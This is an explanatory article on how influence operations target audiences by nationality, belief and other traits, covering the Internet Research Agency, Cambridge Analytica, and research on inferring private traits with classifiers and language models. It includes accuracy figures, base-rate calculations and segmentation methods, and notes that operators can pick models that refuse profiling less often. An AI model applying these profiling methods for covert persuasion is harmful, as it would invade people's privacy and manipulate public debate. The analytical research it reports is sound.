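# AI and the targeting of influence operations by nation, belief and other traits

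## What influence operations are and how people targeted audiences before generative AI

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, usually by people who hide that they are running it. This concealment separates it from ordinary advertising and campaigning, which use many of the same techniques openly. Definitions vary a little. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, includes any effort to sway public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity.

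Operators rarely address a whole country. They choose people by trait, meaning any attribute that can be used to pick out or address an audience, such as nationality, religion, political view, age or personality. A segment is a group of people whom an operation treats as one audience because they share traits. Targeting means choosing whom to address. Tailoring means changing the message to suit them, and is called personalisation when the message is for one individual. A charity that mails the same leaflet only to pensioners is targeting without tailoring. Microtargeting combines targeting and tailoring for small segments or individuals.

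Two kinds of artificial intelligence are relevant to this work. In the early 2010s, advertisers and campaigns were already using machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, to estimate people's traits. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Its most important form here is the large language model, a system trained on text that can read, write, translate and classify language. Two well-documented cases from the 2010s provide most of the baseline for judging what these models change. In one, a Russian company wrote its propaganda by hand, and in the other, a British-American consultancy sold personality profiles of voters.

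### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg, funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose staff posed online as ordinary citizens of the countries they were trying to influence. In *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the fullest official account of the IRA's American work, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the Russian government had tasked and supported the agency's interference in that election. Citing press interviews with former employees, the committee reported that the IRA had about 400 staff in 2015, working 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. Only some of them wrote for Americans. The IRA's United States department had more than 80 employees in July 2016, according to the Department of Justice's 2018 press release *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian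 Individuals and Three Russian Companies*.

The agency's spending is harder to determine because the agency was part of a larger programme called Project Lakhta. In *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*, the FBI agent David Holt (2018) put the programme's spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Those sums also paid for work aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, so they are an upper limit on spending for the American effort. Like the Justice Department's staff figure, they are allegations in a criminal case.

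Advertisements were a very small part of this. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted nearly 3,400 of them on Facebook and Instagram, costing about $100,000 in total over two years, compared with 61,500 unpaid Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The unpaid Facebook content also reached more people than the advertisements, more than 126 million Americans compared with 11.4 million, according to *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*, by the Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee.

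The advertisements matter despite their low cost because each came with a record of the traits its buyer had selected. Facebook offered three ways to choose an audience. An advertiser could upload a list of names, phone numbers or email addresses, ask Facebook to find people resembling those on a list (a "lookalike" audience), or build a formula from attributes such as age, place, interests and behaviour. *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues, 2018) examined the 905 advertisements with the most views, clicks, spending or clicks per view. None used contact lists and 1.1% used lookalikes. Almost all the rest relied on attributes, and 78% combined two or more interests or behaviours, with up to 39 attributes in a single formula.

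Ribeiro and colleagues call the formulas very complex, whereas Facebook told the Senate that the targeting was "relatively rudimentary". Facebook's description seems more accurate. A long formula could still describe a broad group, as in one advertisement that listed 13 interests, including Islam and Ramadan, that all pointed towards the same broad audience. Writing a long formula also took little knowledge, because Facebook's own tool suggested related interests once someone had entered one. About 64% of the advertisements contained at least three attributes that the tool would have suggested.

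*The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, by Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, is the best source on the segments. They grouped the selected interests by how often they occurred together, checked the groups by hand, and arrived at 20 categories, including "none" and "other". The table gives eight of these, with roubles converted at the 2016 average rate.

| Segment | Advertisements | Spending (US$, approx.) | Times shown | Clicks |
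|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American politics and culture | 841 | 11,400 | 13.6 million | 1.4 million |
| No interest selected | 753 | 13,300 | 4.0 million | 346,000 |
| Conservative politics and culture | 166 | 15,400 | 2.9 million | 254,000 |
| Latin American culture | 143 | 1,800 | 4.7 million | 548,000 |
| LGBT rights and social liberalism | 70 | 5,400 | 950,000 | 80,000 |
| Muslim American politics and culture | 57 | 3,900 | 520,000 | 17,000 |
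| Native American history and culture | 18 | 90 | 35,000 | 4,300 |
| Texan identity | 11 | 590 | 61,000 | 4,400 |

The advertisements targeted people by race, religion, region and politics, but only in broad groups. More than a quarter of the advertisements in this count selected no interest. Location mattered less than press coverage of "swing state" targeting implied. Only 760 advertisements specified one, and Howard and colleagues think race influenced the choice of places more than the electoral map did.

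The agency tailored its messages to the same blocks, sometimes in opposite directions. Its main page for Muslim Americans praised the values and history of Islam, while its pages for conservatives described Muslims as terrorists. It encouraged conservatives to vote for Donald Trump and told other groups to stay at home or back someone other than Hillary Clinton. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the tailored messages had a median click rate of 10.8%, compared with an industry average of about 0.9%, though clicks show interest and are little evidence that anyone changed their mind.

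### Cambridge Analytica

The IRA chose people by the interests Facebook had listed for them. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, promised more precise targeting by estimating each voter's personality and using it to decide whom to address and how. Its method was an early example of trait inference, which means estimating a person's traits from data such as posts, likes or contacts.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, described the steps in its complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict scores on the OCEAN scale, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, built an app that paid American users a few dollars to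 answer a survey and share their likes. Because he had both survey answers and likes for the same people, Kogan could train an algorithm to predict the answers from the likes alone. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect the likes of those users' friends, who had not used it. The app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 participants and on 50 to 65 million other people, at least 30 million of whom were identifiable Americans. Kogan scored them, generally treating a score as reliable only if the person had liked ten or more pages, and then matched the scores to voter records, because a campaign could not use a score without knowing which voter it belonged to.

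The FTC alleged that the company had deceived survey participants. About half of them had at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then assured them that it would not download identifiable information, but it did. In a later opinion, the FTC found that the company had gathered the data deceptively. The company, by then bankrupt, never responded to the complaint.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reviewed 700 terabytes of material from Cambridge Analytica and its associates. It concluded that the firm had bought large amounts of commercial data, mainly on American voters, and combined them with Kogan's, but had built its models mostly from "off the shelf" tools. Some of the firm's staff worried about its leaders' public claims about their impact. The regulator also found no involvement by the firm in Britain's 2016 referendum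 on European Union membership, beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, so the regulator's account is incomplete.

The two inquiries establish that a company could score tens of millions of people in 2014 with ordinary statistical tools. Neither set out to test whether messages matched to personality win votes. The company's reputation for swaying those people comes largely from its own publicity.

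### Where human labour set the limit

Cambridge Analytica scored people automatically and could add another million at little extra cost. The IRA needed people to write its material, and most of what is known about its working day concerns the shortage of workers who could do this.

Targeting began with language. Staff who wanted to join the agency's Facebook department had to pass a test of their English and of their ability to comment on American politics, and one former employee told the *Washington Post* that the department paid double. Howard and colleagues found that at least 57% of the agency's tweets were in Russian and 36% in English, so at most 7% were in all other languages combined, although the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes operations in dozens of countries. The quality of the English varied. The page "Army of Jesus" advised its more than 216,000 followers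 to "Never hold on anything tighter than you holding unto God!" The page evidently kept a large following despite such errors, so fluency may have mattered less for some audiences than the agency's pay scale suggests.

Local knowledge took longer to acquire. In 2014 two employees travelled to the United States and stopped in nine states to gather intelligence. Others read tens of thousands of comments to learn how Americans argue online. One operative, posing as an American, learned from a Texas activist group that the agency should concentrate on "purple states". Managers then turned these findings into written guidance. Holt quotes an employee's instruction from October 2017 not to use headlines from Breitbart, a right-wing site, in liberal groups, or from the *Washington Post* in conservative ones. For LGBT people of colour, the same employee recommended short text in large type with a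 colourful picture. This manual tailoring depended on somebody forming a view of each group, and that view could be a crude stereotype.

Writing time was the tightest constraint. One employee's quota for a shift was five political posts, ten non-political ones and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Managers fined people who recycled old material, so reaching a new audience required new writing. Most of the writing carried no political message, because a false persona is more believable if it also posts about ordinary life. "Army of Jesus" posted devotional lines for days and then, a week before the 2016 election, claimed that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. Only about 7% of the agency's Facebook posts and 6% of its tweets named either main candidate.

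According to documents leaked in 2014, each worker had to maintain personas on six Facebook accounts, with at least three posts a day, and Twitter staff had to manage ten accounts and tweet 50 times a day. If all 80 people in the American department had done both jobs, they would have run about 480 Facebook and 800 Twitter accounts, which is a rough upper limit. A Russian press estimate put the department's output in the summer of 2016 at a little over 1,000 pieces of content a week, or about a dozen per employee. This suggests either that the quotas were aspirational or that the estimate left out comments and reposts.

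### Four claims that can be true separately

Language models can do at least some of this work. The broader statement that AI transforms the targeting of influence operations contains four different claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The coverage claim is that AI lets an operation address more audiences. For example, an agency that had worked in Russian and English might now publish in 30 languages with the same staff. The claim could be true even if hardly anyone read what the agency published.

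Granularity is how narrow each audience segment with its own message is. The claim is that AI makes it affordable to write for a few hundred people, or even one, whereas the IRA mostly wrote for large blocks such as conservatives or African Americans. An operation can become more granular while still targeting only one country.

The claim about persuasion is that a message tailored by AI shifts the reader's opinion further than a general message would. Researchers usually express such shifts in percentage points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. Dividing an audience into finer segments does not guarantee a larger shift, because the trait inferred about a person may be wrong or may have no bearing on how they respond.

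Delivery means getting a message in front of its intended audience, and exposure means that a real person sees or hears it. The IRA paid Facebook to deliver some of its messages and delivered the rest through pages it built up over months. Even if a model can produce perfectly tailored text at little cost, that text reaches nobody when it is posted from an account without followers.

### The Breakout Scale

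Outsiders can seldom observe whether an operation persuaded anyone, and they rarely know what it was trying to achieve, but they can see how far its content travelled. *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, therefore proposed six categories that researchers can assign as soon as they find an operation, using only public traces. In the table, the first four examples are invented and the last two come from the IRA.

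| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Members of a single Facebook group for gun owners share a false story among themselves |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Gun owners pass the story on through Facebook and Twitter |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Veterans' groups and church groups pick it up on both |
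| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper quotes a false persona as an ordinary voter |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | The broadcaster Sean Hannity and the former ambassador Michael McFaul unwittingly spread IRA content by engaging with it |
| Six | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Two IRA Facebook groups, one for Texan patriots and one for Muslims, organise opposing protests on the same Texas street in May 2016 |

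The scale rates spread, so a high category does not show that anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that seek to go viral but finds it limited for others. It is an awkward fit for microtargeting, because an operation that set out to reach 500 particular people, and reached all of them in a single online group, would be in Category One.

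## How software infers nationality, belief and other traits

Trait-inference software takes in records such as likes or posts and usually gives a score for each trait, for example a 70% probability that someone votes Republican. Whoever runs the software decides how high the score must be before they treat that person as a Republican. To measure accuracy, researchers take people whose traits they already know, withhold the answers from the software, and compare its guesses with the truth. Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because studies differ in whom they test and what they accept as the truth.

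### Classifiers trained on labelled people

The older method uses a classifier, a program that learns to sort people into categories from examples already labeled with the correct category. The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). Kosinski and Stillwell worked at the University of Cambridge, where Kogan took up the same idea a year later for Cambridge Analytica.

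They had the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also supplied profile details or taken psychological tests. They built a table with one row for each person and one column for each of 55,814 liked items, putting a 1 wherever a person had liked an item and a 0 everywhere else. Almost every cell in such a table is 0. The researchers therefore compressed it with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds columns which tend to go together, and ended up with 100 summary numbers per person. For yes-or-no traits they then used logistic regression, which multiplies each summary number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

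p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₀₀c₁₀₀))

Here the c's are the person's summary numbers, the b's are the weights and a is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known answers as closely as possible. The researchers trained the model on nine-tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until every volunteer had been tested.

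The model scored 82% at telling Christians from Muslims, 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans and 95% at telling African Americans from white Americans. The 82% is the chance that, given one random Muslim and one random Christian, the model assigns the Muslim the higher probability of being Muslim. Random guessing would score 50%. This score is different from the share of people the model would label correctly. About 90% of the religion sample was Christian, so a program that labelled everybody Christian would have been right about 90% of the time while identifying no Muslims.

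Personality, the basis of what Cambridge Analytica sold, was much harder to predict from likes. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other three OCEAN traits. A correlation of 0.43 means that likes account for about 18% of the variation in people's openness scores. But when people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so the scores being predicted were not very stable themselves.

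Very little of this depended on people announcing their traits. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied instead on likes for popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were somewhat more common among gay users. Even a single like provided some information, and each further like added less than the one before.

### Why most of a flagged group can be wrong

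A trait's base rate is the share of the population that has it. When the base rate is low, most of the people that even a good classifier flags don't have the trait.

Suppose 2% of a population belongs to a small religious minority, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of members whom it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of non-members whom it correctly leaves alone. Among 10,000 people there are 200 members, of whom the classifier flags 180. There are also 9,800 non-members, and it wrongly flags 10% of them, or 980. The flagged group therefore contains 1,160 people, and the share who are members is

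180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 15.5%.

If half the population had the trait, 90% of the people the same classifier flagged would have it. If only 2% had it, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% for even half the flagged people to have the trait.

Members are nearly eight times as common in the flagged group as in the population, and the group includes 90% of all members, which is a good result for an operator showing cheap advertisements. But an operator who addresses each person in the group as a fellow believer would be wrong more than five times in six. A later section covers how such mistakes affect persuasion. Test samples tend to hide the problem because researchers often balance them so that each category is equally common.

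### Language models and ordinary text

A classifier must be trained on data from many people whose traits are labelled, and it can infer only those traits. With a large language model, a user can instead paste a person's posts into a prompt and ask for the writer's age, home town or politics, without labelling data or retraining the model. The model can often answer because its training text already contained associations between such traits and the words people use.

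*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter complaining about the wait for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne. OpenAI's GPT-4 named the city from the complaint. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) works through a post that mentions an Industrial Area roundabout, the sunset prayer, the price of karak tea, and coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. Together these details point to Doha and to an age of about 28 to 33, although the writer stated neither.

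Staab and colleagues tested this ability on 520 Reddit profiles from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They read the profiles themselves and recorded up to eight attributes for each, which took about 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched their label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses did so in 95.2%. The researchers estimate that using the model cost a hundredth as much as human labelling and took 1/240 of the time. After a commercial tool had deleted places, names, dates and organisations, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

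The headline figure is weaker evidence about the average internet user than it appears. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the labellers were sure enough to supply 1,066 of them. The test therefore covered only the quarter of cases in which a careful human reader could already work out the answer, and it treated that reader's judgement as the truth. Staab and colleagues showed that a model can replace a human profiler at very low cost, but not how much a typical person's posts reveal.

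*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering it. The researchers studied 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age or sex in the tags beside their usernames, and removed comments that disclosed these traits directly. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, then queries it. The system inferred age correctly for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%, though an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. Giving GPT-4o the posts directly, as Staab and colleagues had done, was more accurate but failed for seven users whose histories were too long for the model to read at once.

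The system also recorded which posts led to each guess, and for a typical user these were about 3% of the total. Given those posts alone, the model still identified the trait correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A long history seems to help largely because it is more likely to contain a few revealing remarks.

Some models can also collect a person's posts on their own. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave web-connected models only a username on X and asked for the person's age, gender, social class and politics. They report moderate to high accuracy, including on 1,384 survey participants from several countries. For a few invented accounts with short histories, the models relied on names and profile pictures, which biased their guesses about gender and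 politics.

### Political alignment from everyday conversation

Influence operations most obviously need to know people's politics, which people do not always state. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell Republicans from Democrats even when they are discussing subjects other than politics, in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*.

The researchers used two sets of Americans. The first was 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had named their party on their profiles and had written 22,265 arguments in 23 topic categories. The second was 1,000 Reddit users sampled from r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats, all with a positive average comment score from fellow members. The researchers treated membership as a sign of party. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, discarded any posted in those two forums, and merged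 each person's comments in each remaining forum into a single text. To check the labels, five of the researchers guessed the party behind 50 sample comments, and their majority guess matched the forum 92% of the time.

The researchers then prompted GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that people can run on their own computers, to guess the writer's party from each text and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Since most people had written several texts, the researchers tried different ways of combining the guesses. The most accurate was usually a majority vote among only the guesses to which the model gave its highest confidence rating.

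The table gives GPT-4o's results as F1 scores, which fall when the model misses members of a party or wrongly assigns other people to it. With two equally common parties, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Source and topic | Score for a single text | Score for a person, from the most confident guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, non-political topics | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Debate.org, politics | 0.71 | 0.75 |
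| Reddit, non-political topics | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.78 | 0.83 |

A single non-political text gives a weak signal. On such texts, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled Debate.org users scored 0.61, about the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better than the classifier when the researchers combined each person's texts, in large part because of its confidence ratings. Its guesses were close to chance on the texts it rated with the lowest confidence, but scored above 0.8 on those it rated with the highest. An operator could therefore drop the uncertain cases and keep a smaller but more reliable list.

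On Debate.org, the models inferred a person's party from arguments about religion almost as well as from arguments about politics (0.74 compared with 0.75). Science (0.70) and health (0.69) came next, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites, which suggests that it reflects the topics themselves. Topics revealed more when their language resembled political language and, on Debate.org, also when the same people took part in political discussions.

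The researchers then ranked individual words by the model's average confidence across the texts containing them. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" ranked high, as did "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". "Penny", "foods" and "space" ranked low. Some high-ranking words came mainly from one side, as "Taylor Swift" did from Democrats on Reddit. But Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model must have been using the surrounding text, which a simple count of partisan words would miss.

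The results look stronger than they would be in practice, partly because the "non-political" category on Reddit includes forums such as climateskeptics, filed under science, and MarchAgainstNazis, filed under society. When Lee and colleagues used a trained filter to remove political-sounding texts, GPT-4o's score for a person's remaining texts was 0.67 on Debate.org and 0.72 on Reddit. A signal remained, but the Reddit score was lower than the 0.80 in the table.

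The choice of people matters more, because everyone in the study was a Republican or a Democrat who had already signalled their affiliation in some way, and the model could choose only between those two answers. A real population also includes independents and people with no interest in politics. They would probably be harder to place, and a two-way test would assign them all to a party. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to people who are less open about their politics.

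### Which traits are easy and which are hard

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, ran a much harder test as a side experiment. They used X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own traits in a survey. The models saw only the text of a post, which averaged 92 characters. GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini declined to guess in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the trait. Anthropic's Claude usually answered and was right about race 79% of the time, but always answering "white" would have done equally well because 79% of the panel was white. Claude correctly identified the race of 96% of the white writers, 17% of the Black writers and 22% of the Hispanic writers.

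The ads a person sees are another kind of record, and they reflect what a platform's software has inferred about that person. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of 435,314 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. They compared its guesses about the volunteers with guesses based only on national statistics.

The table compares these results with those for GPT-4 in 2023. It gives the percentage of correct answers, with the score for guessing from averages in brackets. The scores depend a lot on the test, and the income categories in particular differ between studies.

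| Trait | Staab and colleagues: Reddit profiles, only where a human could tell | Chen and colleagues: advertisements seen over time | Pagan and colleagues: one short post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 98 | 75 (50) | 69 (54) |
| Place of birth | 93 | not tested | not tested |
| Relationship status | 92 | not tested | no better than average |
| Location | 86 | not tested | not tested |
| Age | 78 | 41 (21) | no better than average |
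| Occupation or employment status | 72 | 62 (57) | not tested |
| Education | 68 | 45 (27) | no better than average |
| Income | 63 | 9 (9) | no better than average |
| Party | not tested | 40 (20) | no better than average |
| Left-right ideology | not tested | not tested | 35 (31) |
| Race | not tested | not tested | 79 (79) |
| Religiosity | not tested | not tested | no better than average |

Sex is the easiest trait to infer in every column, and income is among the hardest. For the traits in between, the amount and kind of data seem to matter more than the trait itself. Kosinski and colleagues separated Black from white Americans almost perfectly using an average of 170 likes per person, whereas Claude could hardly do so from one post. Similarly, likes distinguished Muslims from Christians fairly well, but a single post revealed nothing useful about how religious its author was, though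 that is a different and probably subtler trait.

Narrow categories are harder to infer than broad ones. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) compared models at inferring people's occupations from 50 of their tweets, and GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek did worse with detailed occupational categories than with broad ones. An influence operation would need the detailed categories to address nurses separately from other health workers.

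Newer models should improve some of these figures, but perhaps not all. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues on 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 identified gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. For political party, GPT-5 scored 25% and GPT-4o 26%, about the same as the human volunteers' 25%. A short run of advertisements may contain too little political information for a better model to improve the result.

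Some models refuse to infer people's traits more often than others, and an operator can choose one that complies. In 2023, the OpenAI and Meta models that Staab and colleagues tested never refused, while Google's refused 10.7% of the time. Pagan and colleagues found much higher refusal rates, but not for Claude.

### Other languages and countries

Most of this evidence concerns people writing in English, many of them American. None of these studies tests nationality itself. The closest traits they test are location and place of birth, and GPT-4's 93% accuracy for place of birth was measured on at most 50 labels.

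Accuracy probably varies by language. A model can link "hook turn" to Melbourne only if its training data included enough about the city, and it may miss equivalent phrases in languages with less text online. *AuthBench* (2026) provides indirect evidence from matching texts by the same author, a task that differs from inferring religion but also depends on detecting small differences in wording. The best model differed by language, and one model's score ranged from 0.19 to 0.42 across ten languages.

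Results for politicians outside the United States are much stronger. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a language model's left-right scores for 225 members of the Swiss parliament correlated at 0.963 with scores based on their votes. Politicians are an easy case, because their party membership is public and would probably produce a high correlation by itself. Even here, the model placed Social Democrats further to the right than the vote-based scores did.

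In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) trained models to place German texts on a left-to-right scale, on material including 535,200 tweets by members of the Bundestag. They concluded that training data from the right domain can matter as much as model size. If that holds more generally, an operation working outside English may still need labelled local examples, which language models were expected to make unnecessary. It would also need categories that fit the country, because a system built to separate Republicans from Democrats has no obvious use in a country with six parties. The Australian result of 40% for party shows how much harder the task becomes with more than two options.

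### Averages for places

An operator can often skip inference, because census offices and electoral authorities publish the composition of towns and districts, usually for free. If 80% of a town's voters chose one party, an operator who assumes that every voter there supports it will be right four times in five. That is about as accurate as GPT-4o was with Reddit users' non-political writing, and it requires no personal data. The IRA may have used averages like these to choose which places to target, a choice that Howard and colleagues linked to race.

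The average does not identify the other 20% of residents. Inference about individuals is most useful in mixed places, where guessing from the average is close to a coin toss, and for traits that are spread thinly across a country. The two methods also work well together. If an operator applies the classifier from the earlier example in a district where 20% of people belong to the minority, it will correctly flag 1,800 of every 10,000 residents and wrongly flag 800. Choosing that district therefore raises the share of flagged people who are members from 15.5% to 69%, without any change to the software.

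Studies of trait inference seldom compare their results with averages for places. Chen and colleagues did so only at the national level, and their comparison overstates the model's advantage because their volunteers did not represent the country's population. Only 3% of them chose the party that was most popular nationally. Always guessing the sex that is more common in the census was right for 36% of them, so always guessing the other sex would have been right for 64%. Gemini was right for 75%, so its advantage over that simple guess was 11 points, less than half its advantage over a random guess.

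## How populations are divided into audiences and messages tested on simulated people

Trait inference produces a table with a row for each person and a column for each estimated trait. Before writing any messages, the operator must decide which people to treat as one audience. The simplest way is to write a rule by hand, such as "women over 60 who probably vote conservative". Alternatively, clustering software groups people with similar traits, and an analyst then works out what each group has in common.

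### Clustering

Clustering treats each person as a point in space, with one dimension for each trait. Someone aged 45 who scores 5 out of 10 for religiosity sits at the point (45, 5), close to people of similar age and belief. The best-known method, k-means, divides the points into k clusters, where k is a number the analyst chooses. It looks for the division that makes this sum as small as possible:

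J = Σⱼ Σ_(i in cluster j) ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is person i's point and μⱼ is the average position of everyone in cluster j, so J adds up each person's squared distance from the centre of their own cluster. The software starts with k trial centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster.

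The table shows an invented town of nine people. Three of them live beside a planned motorway.

| | Aged 25 | Aged 45 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity 10 | Ana | Ben (by the motorway) | Carl |
| Religiosity 5 | Dina (by the motorway) | Emil | Fay |
| Religiosity 0 | Gus | Hana | Ivo (by the motorway) |

Suppose the analyst asks for three clusters. If age is measured in years, the best division follows the columns, with J = 150, compared with 2,400 for the rows. The segments are the young, the middle-aged and the old. If age is measured in decades, the rows have the lower J, 24 compared with 150, and the segments become the devout, the moderate and the secular. Analysts often try to avoid this problem by rescaling every trait to the same spread. In this town, that produces a block of four people, a line of three and a pair. Eight arrangements of that kind are equally good, so the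 result depends on where the trial centres started.

Adding a cluster can always lower J, which reaches zero when everyone has their own cluster, so analysts can't choose the number of clusters just by minimizing J. They commonly look for the number beyond which another cluster lowers J only slightly. With age measured in decades, J is 174 for one cluster, 61.5 for two, 24 for three and 18 for four, which suggests using three. With age measured in years, the same check also suggests three clusters, but they group people differently.

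Suppose that only the three people who live beside the motorway would share a post opposing it. Each row and each column contains one of them, so whether the analyst segments by age or by religiosity, a third of each segment would share it, the same fraction as in the whole town. Home address would have identified all three, but it was not among the traits.

Real populations are more clustered than this one, though not always by much. In *AI in Precision Persuasion*, a 2024 study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts planned a mock hostile campaign about European farmers' protests. They clustered social media posts by topic, using a method that finds dense groups of points, needs no preset number of clusters and leaves out stray points. It found 90 topics on Facebook, 115 on X and 163 on the Russian network VKontakte, which the researchers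 merged by hand into broader ones. They questioned whether such clusters exist at all in such noisy data.

### Communities of followers

Social networks also record who follows whom, and an analyst can use these links to group accounts without estimating any traits. Community-detection software looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. A common measure is modularity, the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the same accounts had linked at random. If an analyst splits a network into two groups with equal shares of the links, random linking would put about half the links inside the groups. If 80% are inside, modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The software tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest score.

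This works in any language, but a follow shows attention but not necessarily agreement, since journalists and opponents follow politicians too. A community may also have formed around a football club or a home town, in which case membership is weak evidence of a person's politics. In large networks, the division with the highest modularity can merge small groups that are distinct, which is a drawback for an operator who wants narrow segments.

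### Describing what a group cares about

Language models can now explain the clusters and communities that other methods find but leave unexplained. Haiduchyk and colleagues gave an assistant built on GPT-4o the posts of about 1,700 accounts and had it group the users by attitude. They then asked it what concerned the group that opposed the farmers' protests. According to the model, members of this group on Facebook cared about the environment and believed that right-wing extremists had hijacked the protests, those on X complained of chaos and inconvenience, and those on VKontakte stressed law and order.

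A writer could use those differences, but there is little evidence that they are real. The researchers had already selected accounts partly by the sentiment of their posts, and they did not check the descriptions with the users. The model also rated all three groups' agreeableness at exactly −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests that the score carried little information. Haiduchyk and colleagues warn that the assistant would estimate a group's education if asked, even without the data to do so. A model given the posts of Ana, Dina and Gus would probably write a convincing account of what young people in the town want, even if the three had only their age in common.

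### Target audience analysis

Armed forces call this work target audience analysis, and did it long before they had such software. NATO doctrine defines it as "the focused examination of targeted audiences to create desired effects". *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in NATO's own psychological operations, which the alliance's rules require to be truthful and openly attributed. Planners choose a behaviour to change, study the people whose behaviour matters, and check afterwards whether it changed.

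Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend the COM-B framework, which explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. For the motorway, an analyst would ask whether residents know how to object, whether there is a meeting they can attend, and whether they care enough to go. Age and religiosity may affect none of these, so the researchers consider demographics useful but insufficient. They are also wary of personality profiles, because people tend to overestimate the influence of character on behaviour and underestimate that of circumstances.

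They borrow five tests of a usable segment from marketing. Its members must be alike enough for one strategy to suit them all. The segment must fit the campaign's goals and be large enough to justify the effort. The campaign must also be able to tell who belongs to the segment, and to reach at least one segment. Clustering helps most with identifying members, but it cannot guarantee that they will respond alike, as the motorway example shows.

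Software speeds up reading and sorting, but interviews and focus groups remain slow. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues warn that a tight budget could force a choice between software and these slower methods. They add that some past military campaigns failed because their targeting lacked nuance, and that critics blamed too much reliance on data tools and too little human contact.

### Simulated audiences

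A simulated audience seems to remove the need for that choice. The user describes a person, for example a 39-year-old American man with a degree and conservative views, and instructs a language model to answer questions as him. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a simulated survey. To test a message, the user shows it to some of the simulated people and not to others, and the difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect. Comparing 50 versions of a message this way takes hours, and no real person sees any of them.

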